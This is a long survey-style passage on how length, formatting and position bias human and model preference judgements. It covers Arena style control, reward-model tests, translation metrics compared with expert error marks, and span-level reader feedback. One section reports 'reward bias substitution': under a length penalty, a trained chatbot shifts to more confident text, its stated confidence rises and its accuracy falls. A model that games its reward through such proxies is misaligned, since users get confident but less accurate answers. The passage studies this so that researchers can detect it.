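The ranking on Chatbot Arena comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength $\beta$ for each model in place of a score for each answer. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, such as length or the number of bold phrases, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The regression estimates every $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together from the votes. To rank the models as if their answers had the same style, a researcher sets every $z_k$ to zero and compares the $\beta$ values.

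Suppose that $\gamma$ for length is 0.3 and that model A's answer is one unit longer than B's. If the two models are equally strong, the formula gives A a 57% chance of winning. If A wins 57% of such votes, the regression therefore attributes the wins above 50% to length and rates the models as equal. It can separate the effects of length and strength because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. When one model's answers are both better and longer on every prompt, the regression can hardly separate the two effects.

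*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the same idea to votes by a language model. It fitted a regression to those votes and used it to predict the model's preferences if both responses had been equally long. This raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Length had therefore probably influenced the language model's votes more than the human votes.

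*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added controls for emoji and sentiment to Arena's regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. But voters chose between answers as the models wrote them, and Arena warns that a positive tone may be correlated with quality. If so, part of the estimated effect of tone is an effect of quality.

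### Arena-StyleConflict

When people choose the longer answer, a reward model can agree with them just by rewarding length. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from pairs where this shortcut fails. They started with public Arena votes and kept single-turn English conversations with no code and a clear winner. From these they took pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The final test has 1,000 pairs, all with their original answers.

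The five reward models in the study agreed with the human choice in 20.3% to 50.7% of the pairs, with a mean of 32.84%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of the models therefore gave higher scores for something that these voters overrode, and the obvious candidate is longer, more heavily formatted text.

The figure exaggerates how often reward models disagree with people overall, because Liu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer. Some voters click carelessly or have unusual tastes, so even a model that predicted the majority's taste perfectly would get some of these pairs wrong. A high score doesn't prove good judgement, since a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The test is more informative alongside a matching set in which people chose the longer answer.

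### Shallow preference signals

Tokens near the start of an answer may also carry more of the information that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of both answers in every training pair and trained reward models on these shortened answers. They used three public preference datasets and a small Gemma model, and tested the reward models on RewardBench. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

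| Training data | Complete answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |

Training on half of each answer worked about as well as training on the whole, and in one dataset it worked better. But the effect varied widely by task. With only the first 40% of the Skywork answers, accuracy rose from 70.43% to 81.01% on reasoning but fell from 80.73% to 70.39% on ordinary chat. The gain on RLHFlow with half-length answers came almost entirely from reasoning. So the early part of an answer doesn't hold everything that matters, especially in chat, where taste presumably matters most.

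DPO gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against a standard opponent, as judged by GPT-4o, was 21.45% before training. It was 24.90% after training on complete answers, 25.19% after training on the first halves, and 21.13% after training on the first quarters. Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model at each position, and found that training had changed its predictions most at the first tokens and less as the answer went on.

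These results show that the first half is enough to train on, but not that the second half adds little. If an answer opens with its conclusion and then explains it, both halves may give the same evidence of its quality. Training models on the second halves for comparison would help to settle this. Cutting answers in half also doesn't remove the effect of length, because half of a long answer is still longer than half of a short one. The raters judged complete answers, so the experiment doesn't show where in the text they formed their opinion. Qi and colleagues warn that training on the openings may improve test results while moving models further from what people value.

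Influence and human attention may appear to match only because both decline from the beginning of a text to its end. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the attribution falls steadily from 10 for the first to 1 for the last, and a reader who skims marks the first and third. The attribution then predicts the marked tokens with an AUC of 15/16, or 0.94. Numbering any ten tokens from 10 down to 1 would give the same AUC for those marks, without a model. Comparing tokens only within the answer doesn't solve this, because the decline occurs within the answer.

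### Controls

The false match in the pooled example disappears if the researcher calculates the AUC separately for each answer and then averages. This removes the effect of every difference between answers, including length, overall score and how freely an annotator marks. Each answer needs at least one marked and one unmarked token, so answers without any marks drop out. To account for position, the researcher can report the AUC of a ranking by position alone next to the attribution's. Both are 0.94 in the ten-token example, so the attribution predicts the marks no better than position does.

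For choices between whole answers, length matching means keeping only pairs of similar length, as in a later experiment on vocabulary. The method needs no assumption about how length affects preference, but it discards data, and the remaining pairs may be unusual and can still differ in formatting or tone. People may also favour an answer because of its position on the screen. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between two answers, randomised which answer appeared on the left.

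Editing one feature at a time gives the most direct evidence of cause. Fein and colleagues did this with longer versions of correct answers, and the same approach works for a single bold phrase or exclamation mark. But a language model usually does the rewriting, and it tends to change other things as well. To correct for this when testing verbosity and emoji, Liu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a matched control rewrite from the effect of the intended one. They also dedicated part of their method to changes that all the rewrites shared.

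When edits aren't practical, a regression can include the rival explanations as covariates. For token $i$ in answer $j$, one version is

$$\log\frac{P(m_{ij}=1)}{1-P(m_{ij}=1)}=\alpha_j+b\,a_{ij}+\sum_k c_k x_{ijk}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if a person marked the token, $a_{ij}$ is its attribution, and the $x_{ijk}$ are features such as its position, its frequency and whether it is punctuation. With reading times in place of marks, word length belongs in this list. The constant $\alpha_j$ absorbs everything that differs between whole answers. If $b$ is close to zero, the attribution has no linear association with the marks beyond what the features account for. The regression can only adjust for features that someone has thought to measure, and it may miss effects that don't follow its linear form.

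A permutation test checks whether a match is larger than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the marks many times, calculates the AUC after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as high as the real one. The way the marks are shuffled determines what the test controls for. In the pooled example, shuffling the marks within each answer gives 0.70 every time, because all the words in an answer have equal influence, so the real value of 0.70 is no higher than chance would produce. Shuffling across all 24 words would give 0.70 or more only 11% of the time. With hundreds of answers like these, the match would be highly significant under the second shuffle, even though it is entirely due to length.

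The shuffle should move each marked span as a block, because scattering its words makes chance matches look rarer than they are. To control for position, the researcher can place the marks from one answer at the same relative positions in another. This preserves people's habit of marking early words but breaks the link to the particular words they marked.

### When length is part of the preference

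One objection to all these controls is that people may want longer or better formatted answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators are often told to choose the more informative answer. More detail usually takes more words. Similarly, someone who asks for a recipe may want a numbered list because it is easier to follow while cooking. In such cases, length and lists help make the answer good, so removing their effect also removes some of the preference.

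Corrections for length sometimes go too far and create the opposite bias. RM-Bench, another test for reward models, has easy pairs, in which the better answer has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, in which it has the plainer style. Shinoda and colleagues corrected FsfairX's scores by subtracting the part predicted by length. Accuracy rose from 49.82% to 80.07% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.43% to 59.64% on the easy pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 71.33% to 71.28%.

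In another experiment, they trained a Llama model on preferences labelled by GRM, with and without a penalty for long answers. The penalty made the model's answers on AlpacaEval about 28% shorter. Its win rate adjusted for length rose from 37.53% to 44.49%, but its unadjusted win rate fell from 47.47% to 40.18%. Which rate a reader prefers will depend on whether they think the extra text was padding or useful detail. A language model judged the answers, so neither rate establishes which ones people would have chosen.

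An experiment can partly separate a preference for length from a preference for detail by lengthening some answers with new information and others with repetition, then asking people to choose. If people favour only the added information, length was a proxy for detail. Without such evidence, it is worth reporting results both with and without a control for length. If influence and preference still match with the control, length alone can't explain the match. If the match disappears, either length created it or the control removed a real preference.

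### Reward bias substitution

Even a justified correction can have side effects. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to be correlated, and a chatbot that can no longer gain reward through one during training may gain it through another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token as the reward. They tested three penalty levels, including no penalty, with four runs at each.

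As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift in both.

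Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident text. Brevity itself may also have contributed to the lower accuracy. If the penalty led a model to use words like "definitely" more often, someone studying its vocabulary could wrongly attribute the increase to raters' preferences.

The shift is hard to see in advance because developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training leads the chatbot to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In the proof, the same corrected reward model gets identical test results in four cases but leads to different outcomes because the chatbots differed at the start. None of 30 published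 works on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to select among its answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

Correcting several features together may limit the problem. Liu and colleagues combined edits to a reward model for up to four features, then used the edited model to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Its answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 after training on the unedited reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged them less sycophantic and rated them slightly higher (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). The ratings covered quality, needless length and sycophancy, but not confidence, the feature that shifted under the length penalty, so they can't rule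 out a shift in confidence or any other unmeasured feature.

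## Translation metrics and the errors that experts mark

Machine translation allows a direct test of whether influential tokens match human judgements. Researchers train automatic metrics to predict the score a person would give a whole translation, much as a reward model predicts which answer a person would choose. Professional translators separately mark the exact words that are wrong. If a metric's score depends on these errors, its most influential tokens should be among the marked words.

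The scores come mostly from direct assessment, in which annotators rate each translation from 0 to 100. The marks come from a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). As Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues explain in *XCOMET* (2023), translators highlight each error, give it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rate it as minor, major or critical. A formula turns the marks into a score:

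$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{c_{\text{minor}}+5\,c_{\text{major}}+10\,c_{\text{critical}}}{25}\right)$$

Each $c$ is the number of errors of that severity. A translation with two minor errors and one major error gets 0.72.

COMET is a widely used metric built on a multilingual language model such as XLM-R. It learns to predict the human score from the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). COMET turns each text into a separate vector and then combines the vectors. UniTE, a rival metric, processes the translation together with the source, the reference or both, so attention can pass directly between a word and its counterpart in another text.

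Rei and colleagues tested versions of both metrics trained on about a million direct assessments in 36 language pairs. The training data contained no marked words, so any match with the experts' marks would have to come from what the metrics had learned about whole translations.

### The comparison with expert marks

Experts marked errors in news and TED talks translated from English into German and Russian, and from Chinese into English. Rei and colleagues compared four attribution methods. Similarity compares each token's embedding with its closest match in the reference or source, and a low value suggests the token has no counterpart there. Gradient size and attention weights work as described earlier. The fourth method multiplies a head's attention weights by the size of the gradient for the vectors the head passes on.

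The table gives averages over the three language pairs, with AUC first and Recall at K second. COMET's similarity result uses the reference only.

| Attribution method | UniTE, source only | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, both | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.604 / 0.262 | 0.653 / 0.314 | 0.646 / 0.309 | 0.679 / 0.352 |
| Gradient size | 0.576 / 0.221 | 0.609 / 0.261 | 0.606 / 0.257 | 0.582 / 0.250 |
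| Attention | 0.620 / 0.254 | 0.653 / 0.301 | 0.659 / 0.342 | 0.608 / 0.268 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.660 / 0.294 | 0.684 / 0.351 | 0.693 / 0.351 | 0.669 / 0.295 |

The best attributions loosely match the errors that translators marked. They rank a marked token above an unmarked one about 69% of the time, and about 35% of the tokens they would highlight are marked, so most of the highlighted words would be acceptable.

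The best recall was 0.43 for German and 0.28 for Russian. Some of that gap may exist because the German marks are longer, at about seven tokens on average compared with two or three for Russian, and randomly chosen tokens are more likely to hit a longer mark. The study reports no chance level for recall, and it doesn't compare the attributions with a ranking by word position or frequency.

The similarity method is also weak evidence about influence, because it never uses the metric's score. Rei and colleagues applied it to XLM-R before any training on human ratings and got an AUC of 0.664 and a recall of 0.331, close to COMET's 0.679 and 0.352. So most of COMET's match with the experts' error marks was present before that training. A word with no counterpart in a good reference is often wrong, and a general multilingual model can find many such words.

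References improved the match for UniTE, but adding the source to the reference made little difference. Rei and colleagues suggest that these metrics may make little use of the source when they have a reference. That can be a problem when the reference is bad, because a correct word can lower the score by differing from it. In *Robust, Interpretable and Efficient MT Evaluation with Fine-tuned Metrics* (Rei, 2024), the English reference for some TED talks contained the equivalent of a major error per sentence. The rank correlation between reference-only UniTE and expert scores was 0.186 with that reference and 0.258 with one from professional translators.

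In one example, an English sentence describes a couple "grabbing a bite to eat". COMET gave the German translation 0.68, well below its average of 0.86 for that language pair. The expert marked the verb *griffen*, a literal rendering of "grabbed", as a major error, but the attribution highlighted other words that were correct. Rei and colleagues consider the highlights faithful to COMET's low score, but they didn't test this by changing the highlighted words.

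### Inserted errors

Most of the marked errors are small faults in good translations. To study serious errors, Rei and colleagues used the tool SMAUG to create about 2,600 corrupted versions of correct Chinese–English translations. In one, a peace initiative proposed by Vietnam became one proposed by Russia. In another, a decision expected to "affect" Spain's tourism industry became one expected to "benefit" it, which the study counts as a negation error. The tool also changed numbers and inserted invented phrases. Because SMAUG controls where each error goes, disagreement between annotators doesn't affect this test.

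These errors were easier to locate from the attributions than those the experts marked, and Recall at K was up to nearly 30% higher for some types. Invented phrases were the easiest to locate for every metric, but they also tend to contain more tokens, which makes chance hits more likely. COMET did worse than the two versions of UniTE that use a reference, especially on negations, names and numbers. Rei and colleagues suspect that this is because COMET encodes each text separately, so different numbers can end up with similar vectors.

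They treat this as a weakness of the metric, and earlier work had found that COMET's scores were insensitive to wrong names and numbers. The attribution result alone couldn't establish this weakness, because the similarity method might miss a changed number that still lowers COMET's score.

Part of COMET's score doesn't depend on the translation's tokens, so attribution over those tokens can't explain it. Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET empty translations and got an average score of 0.335 for English–German, compared with 0.837 for a real system's output. An empty translation should always get zero, but its score varied with the source sentence. For English–Chinese, the empty translation outscored the real one in 6 of 2,075 cases.

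### Choosing attention heads by human marks

The attention results in the table combine the five best heads of each metric. Rei and colleagues cite earlier work for this practice but don't state which data they used to choose the heads. In that earlier work, *COMETKIWI* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) kept the five heads with the highest explainability score on a development set. In the competition it was entered in, that score measured how well the heads located translation errors that people had marked. Choosing heads this way is sensible for building an error detector, but it complicates any claim about what drives the metric.

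When many attention heads are compared, the best can score well partly by luck. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, calculated the AUC of all 384 heads in a model that scores translations without a reference. On Romanian–English data, the heads ranged from 0.39 to 0.79. If none of them carried any information and each AUC had an independent random error of about 0.02, the best of 384 would still reach about 0.56. Choosing the heads on one set of translations and testing them on another removes this effect. Luck can't explain most of the Romanian result, because averaging all 16 heads in the best layer still gave 0.74.

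Even when tested on fresh data, a head chosen for its resemblance to human marks may have little effect on the score. It could locate every error, and the reported match would be excellent, even if the rest of the network didn't use its output.

Rei's thesis also measures influence on the same Romanian–English data by replacing one token at a time with a mask and recording the change in score. This method comes closest to the definition of influence on the score, but it matched the human marks far less well than the best single attention head did. Masking gave an AUC of 0.59 and a recall of 0.36, while the head reached 0.81 and 0.63 when its attention weights were multiplied by the size of the vectors it passes on.

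Some of this gap may come from the masks, which can produce inputs the model handles badly, or from errors that duplicate each other's effect. Rei reports the same trend beyond Romanian, in language pairs such as Estonian–English. The 2023 comparison includes no replacement test, so its best figures may overstate how closely influence on the score follows the experts' marks. Selecting attention heads can't explain all of those figures, since COMET's 0.679 came from similarity, which doesn't use attention heads.

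### Training a metric on the marks

xCOMET takes a different approach and learns the marks directly. Alongside a score for the whole translation, it labels each token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Guerreiro and colleagues first trained it on about a million direct assessments. They then used 176,000 translations with MQM marks, with almost all the weight on the token labels, and finally about 25,000 especially reliable ones, with most of the weight on the score.

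xCOMET also applies the MQM formula to its predicted errors, and the result makes up two-ninths of the final score. A predicted major error therefore lowers the final score by 0.2 × 2/9, or about 0.04, on top of any effect it has on the other parts. Because this link is built in, it isn't evidence that the errors and the score would match without it.

Even with this training, xCOMET often disagreed with the experts about where the errors were. Guerreiro and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged text that experts marked) and recall (the share of marked text that the metric flagged), and gave credit for partial overlaps. The larger version of xCOMET averaged 0.280, slightly above the 0.262 of GPT-4 with five examples in its prompt. These scores show that expert marks are hard to predict even for a model trained on them, though the scores aren't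 comparable with the AUC values above.

Inserted errors were easier to detect. The larger version of xCOMET flagged nothing in only 0.2% of Chinese–English translations with an inserted negation error, 2.9% with a changed number and 6.9% with a changed name. It missed 10.7% of translations with added text. COMET had been weak on negations, names and numbers, and Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of bad translations in xCOMET's training data. The test counted any predicted error as a success, wherever it was in the sentence.

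### Error-span work since 2025

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, found that xCOMET's yes-or-no labels are conservative. On English–Italian translations, human editors had changed 51–60% of the tokens that xCOMET flagged, but it flagged only 26–32% of the tokens they changed. The labels also discard useful information about how likely each token is to be an error. Ranking tokens by xCOMET's error probability instead raised the larger version's average precision, which summarises performance over all possible cut-offs, from 0.43 to 0.56 across six language pairs.

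They also compared the metrics with the corrections of six professional editors, who had edited the same translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts into Italian and Dutch. The table shows how well each method predicted which words an editor changed, with F1 at its best possible cut-off.

| Method | Average precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Mean attention entropy | 0.18 | 0.28 |
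| Uncertainty of the translation model | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| xCOMET (larger version), error probabilities | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Another editor, on average | 0.28 | 0.41 |

xCOMET does about as well as a second editor, although 0.37 looks poor next to a perfect score of 1. Rei and colleagues' figures may look weak partly for the same reason, since their study reports no agreement between experts. The editors' 0.41 can't serve as a ceiling for MQM marks, though. An editor may change a word that an MQM annotator would accept, for instance to make a sentence flow better.

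Attention entropy measures how widely a model spreads its attention. Here it is measured in the model that wrote the translation, so its near-random result doesn't contradict the results for attention inside a metric. The uncertainty in the table is how much a token's probability varies when the researchers randomly switch off parts of the translation model. As more editors were included, this uncertainty more closely tracked the number of editors who changed a word. With only one editor, the leading methods were too close to rank reliably, so in a study with a single annotator, the wrong method could appear best.

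Newer systems mostly predict the errors that experts mark and do not identify which tokens drive a score. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained one Google model to predict scores and another to list errors with their severity and category. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the 2025 overview of the competition they entered, describes accurate error detection and the balance between precision and recall as persistent challenges. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) argues that instructions with a narrow list of error types make a system miss valid errors, while a broad list often produces false alarms, so its method adjusts the list for each translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) still uses xCOMET as a baseline and compares the errors marked by four language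 models, including GPT-5.2, with those marked by professionals.

Human marks may also become less independent of the models. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised existing marks, some of which came from automatic systems. To test whether raters trust earlier marks too much, the researchers marked false major errors on words that none of three human annotators had marked. If raters tend to keep a system's suggestions, its later agreement with the human marks will partly reflect those suggestions.

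### From translations to chatbot answers

A chatbot's reward model usually has no ideal answer to compare with, so the closest parallel in the 2023 comparison is the version of UniTE that compares a translation only with its source. Its best results, an AUC of 0.660 and a recall of 0.294, were the lowest of the four settings, and it had still been trained with references. Experts also share a standard for translation errors, because a translation has to preserve the meaning of its source, while a request for travel advice has many good answers and readers may want different things from them.

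The results are most relevant to factual mistakes in chatbot answers, such as a wrong date or name, because these resemble the errors that MQM covers. They are much less relevant to warmth, useful detail or a clear layout, because MQM annotators mark only faults and the four attribution methods don't record whether a token raised or lowered the score. If a reward model gave more weight to a compliment than to a wrong date, this kind of test would count the compliment as a false alarm, even if readers liked it.

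## Passages that readers like and dislike in chatbot answers

CH-Wang and colleagues had readers of chatbot answers mark the passages they liked and disliked, and explain why. These marks are closer to what a chatbot's reward model has to predict than the marks of translation experts, who look only for errors. But the readers' marks are also harder to use as a standard for attributions.

### The task and the interface

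The researchers collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers on AI, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each document. One question, based on a customer's review of a restaurant, was a request for a staff training programme that balances "sass" with professionalism. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, then wrote two long answers to each question with the document in its prompt.

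Four annotators saw the question, the document and both answers. They highlighted passages they liked in green and those they disliked in red, and a list of possible reasons appeared for each highlight. They were told to choose each passage as if pointing it out to someone else. They then gave reasons for liking or disliking each answer as a whole and chose the better one. The full task took an average of 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone.

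In the 277 answers, disliked spans outnumber liked ones by about nine to one (1,303 to 145). The hard questions and the small model may explain part of that imbalance. The spans are also long, averaging 79 words. Together they contain about 115,000 words, or 415 per answer, although these figures may count some words twice because spans can overlap. A span this long can show which paragraph bothered a reader, but it can't confirm that a particular word in the paragraph was the cause.

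### Reasons for liking and disliking a passage

In a pilot study, three other annotators explained their marks in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. A reader could like a span because it answers the question directly, warns of a pitfall, admits uncertainty or is a little funny. The reasons for dislike include false statements, misrepresented sources, too many options at once, wordiness and plain disagreement.

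Only some of these reasons apply to particular words. If a span contains a false date, the date is the problem. But if a reader ticks "It lacks depth or useful detail", no token in the span is the problem. Repetition involves two passages, and deleting either would fix it. Annotators could also mark the same words green for their content and red for their style. An attribution gives each token a single value, so it can't match both marks.

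The list of reasons for liking a span doesn't include length, although people tend to rate longer answers higher. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. These figures are adjusted for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. Length had the strongest association with ratings of all the features, but the study's survey of people's priorities didn't include it. A reader may choose an answer partly for its length and so have no passage to mark as the reason.

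### Agreement between annotators

All four annotators worked on the same 100 items, so CH-Wang and colleagues could measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often two annotators agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The kappa for choices between whole answers was 0.47. If chance agreement was about 50%, as it would be with two equally popular options and almost no ties, two annotators picked the same answer just under three quarters of the time.

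Agreement was negligible on both the exact spans and the reasons. Because nobody had to mark everything, CH-Wang and colleagues treat this variation as information about the range of people's preferences rather than as disagreement.

If they are right, a reader who left a passage unmarked may still have liked or disliked it. But they didn't test this explanation by showing annotators each other's marks, and readers may instead have different tastes. Adding more annotators will fill the gaps if the marks are incomplete, but if tastes differ, no single set of spans is the right target for an attribution. Either way, we can't expect an attribution to reproduce exact spans that a second annotator wouldn't.

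### Error categories in an earlier study

Agreement was much better in a study that asked about errors and measured agreement in larger units. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators read factual questions, reference passages and a small model's answers. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted whether information was missing.

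Annotators rarely marked exactly the same boundaries here either. But when the researchers split sentences at commas and semicolons, two annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether a piece contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. About 48% of the pieces in the training data did, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was missing information. Chance agreement on missing information would be about 63%, because 75% of the answers were incomplete.

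CH-Wang and colleagues don't report agreement for larger units, so it is unclear how much of the difference in agreement comes from exact boundaries and how much from asking about likes instead of errors. The earlier study also used a qualification test to select 15 annotators and showed them a human-written answer for reference, which probably raised agreement.

Judgements of relevance were nearly a matter of taste, even with error categories. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each category. The model for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence classified 69.6% of pieces of text correctly, while the model for factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. All 20 of the first model's mistakes that the researchers examined involved background information, which annotators sometimes accepted and sometimes marked as irrelevant.

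A reward model trained on choices between whole answers predicted 57.2% of those choices correctly, while the model that compared answers for missing information predicted 70.9% of its comparisons. The researchers conclude that overall verdicts are more ambiguous than judgements about one kind of fault. However, they used a fixed rule to derive the missing-information comparisons from the annotators' corrected answers, which may have made those comparisons easier to predict.

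### Unmarked text and the AUC

An ordinary AUC counts every unmarked word as one the reader didn't mind. Suppose a reader dislikes 40 words in a 100-word answer but marks only 20 of them, at random, and an attribution perfectly ranks all 40 disliked words above the other 60. Of the 80 unmarked words, 20 are also disliked, and a marked word outranks those only half the time, so the AUC is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Recall at 20 falls further, to about 0.5, because only about half of the 20 highest-ranked words are marked, even though the reader dislikes all of them.

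Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give a correction for this problem:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}}-\alpha/2}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of unmarked words that the reader dislikes. In the example it is 0.25, and the formula corrects the AUC to 1. Unmarked dislikes pull the measured AUC towards 0.5, so an $\alpha$ of 0.25 would reduce a true AUC of 0.60 to 0.575.

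The formula assumes that the marked words are a representative sample of all the disliked ones, but readers are more likely to mark the words that bother them most. If the attribution also ranks those 20 words highest, the measured AUC is 1 and the "corrected" value is 1.17, which is impossible.

Some marks may also be wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 error marks that people had made in texts generated from data, and judged 49 correct and 31 incorrect. The rest were partly correct, in the wrong category or impossible to decide. Jain and colleagues have a second formula that accounts for wrong marks. If a quarter of the marked words in the example had been marked by mistake, even a perfect attribution would have a measured AUC of only 0.75. A dislike can't be wrong in quite the same way as an error mark, but readers can still misread a passage or select the wrong text.

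Researchers could estimate $\alpha$ by showing annotators a sample of unmarked passages and asking whether they like or dislike them. They could also leave out text that nobody checked. Wu, Hu and colleagues had told annotators not to look for factual errors in text already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so they excluded sentences with only that kind of mark when they trained the model for factual errors.

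A researcher could also use CH-Wang and colleagues' data to compare disliked words with liked ones, ignoring the unmarked text. But at most 145 of the 277 answers contain a liked span, so calculating an AUC separately for each answer would exclude at least 132 of them.

### Training on disliked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues collected the marks to improve a chatbot. They gave Llama its original answer, one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document, and had it rewrite the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. They paired each new version with the one before it and treated the new one as preferred, so an answer with five disliked spans produced five preference pairs.

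The researchers then trained copies of the same Llama model on different kinds of pairs. Four people made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a language model judged a larger set. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The intervals apply to the difference from the best model in the human comparisons.

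| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
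| Stepwise edits, smaller sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

Stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than ordinary preference pairs, so people would prefer the stepwise-edit model's answer about 73% of the time, with a wide interval of 51% to 81%. Stepwise edits also provided more pairs, but this explains little of the lead, since a smaller sample of them still scored 1620. Human judges couldn't reliably distinguish the four edit-based methods.

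The methods differed in other ways too. The models trained on edits started from a version already trained to imitate the final rewrites, although that step alone hadn't improved the rating. They were also trained with a different loss function, designed for pairs of similar answers, because DPO sometimes failed badly on stepwise edits.

Length may account for part of the gain. The researchers told Llama to keep each edit about as long as the original unless the feedback called for a change. But in the example they print, one sentence about what a customer expects from nacho toppings became two longer ones. They don't report how long the trained models' answers were.

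### Why useful feedback doesn't explain a reward model

The experiment shows that feedback on disliked passages can be useful for training. It doesn't show that a reward model relies on the same words, because CH-Wang and colleagues neither trained nor tested one. The marks affected training only through Llama's rewrites, and Llama also read the annotators' reasons and could change words outside the marked span.

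If a reader marks a rambling paragraph and Llama replaces it with a clear one, training on that pair could improve a chatbot even if an existing reward model gave both versions the same score. That score might depend mainly on a neat list further down. The experiment also provides no evidence about liked passages, because Llama was not asked to rewrite them.

A researcher could still use the rewrites for a direct test by scoring the versions before and after each edit with an existing reward model, then doing the same for an unmarked passage rewritten to a similar length and style. If the score rose more for the marked passages, the reward model would be responding to something readers also disliked. Replacing tokens within those passages could then show which words affected the score.

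For that step, the researcher would need to convert spans into tokens. *Text2Grad* does this by finding the character positions of each quoted span and then the tokens at those positions, so the same marks work for models with different vocabularies. In that study, GPT-4o selected the spans, rather than a person.

No published study appears to compare a chat reward model's token attributions with passages people liked and disliked while controlling for length and style. In related work, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks the score as an answer unfolds, using a reward model trained to give meaningful scores to unfinished text. When a question about the capital of Italy was answered "It is Rome", the score dipped during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome". Many readers might agree with these scores, but the example includes no human annotations.

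*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) applied LIME and a method based on Shapley values to reward models. It found a slight preference for longer and more positive answers, which wasn't enough to explain the models' decisions.

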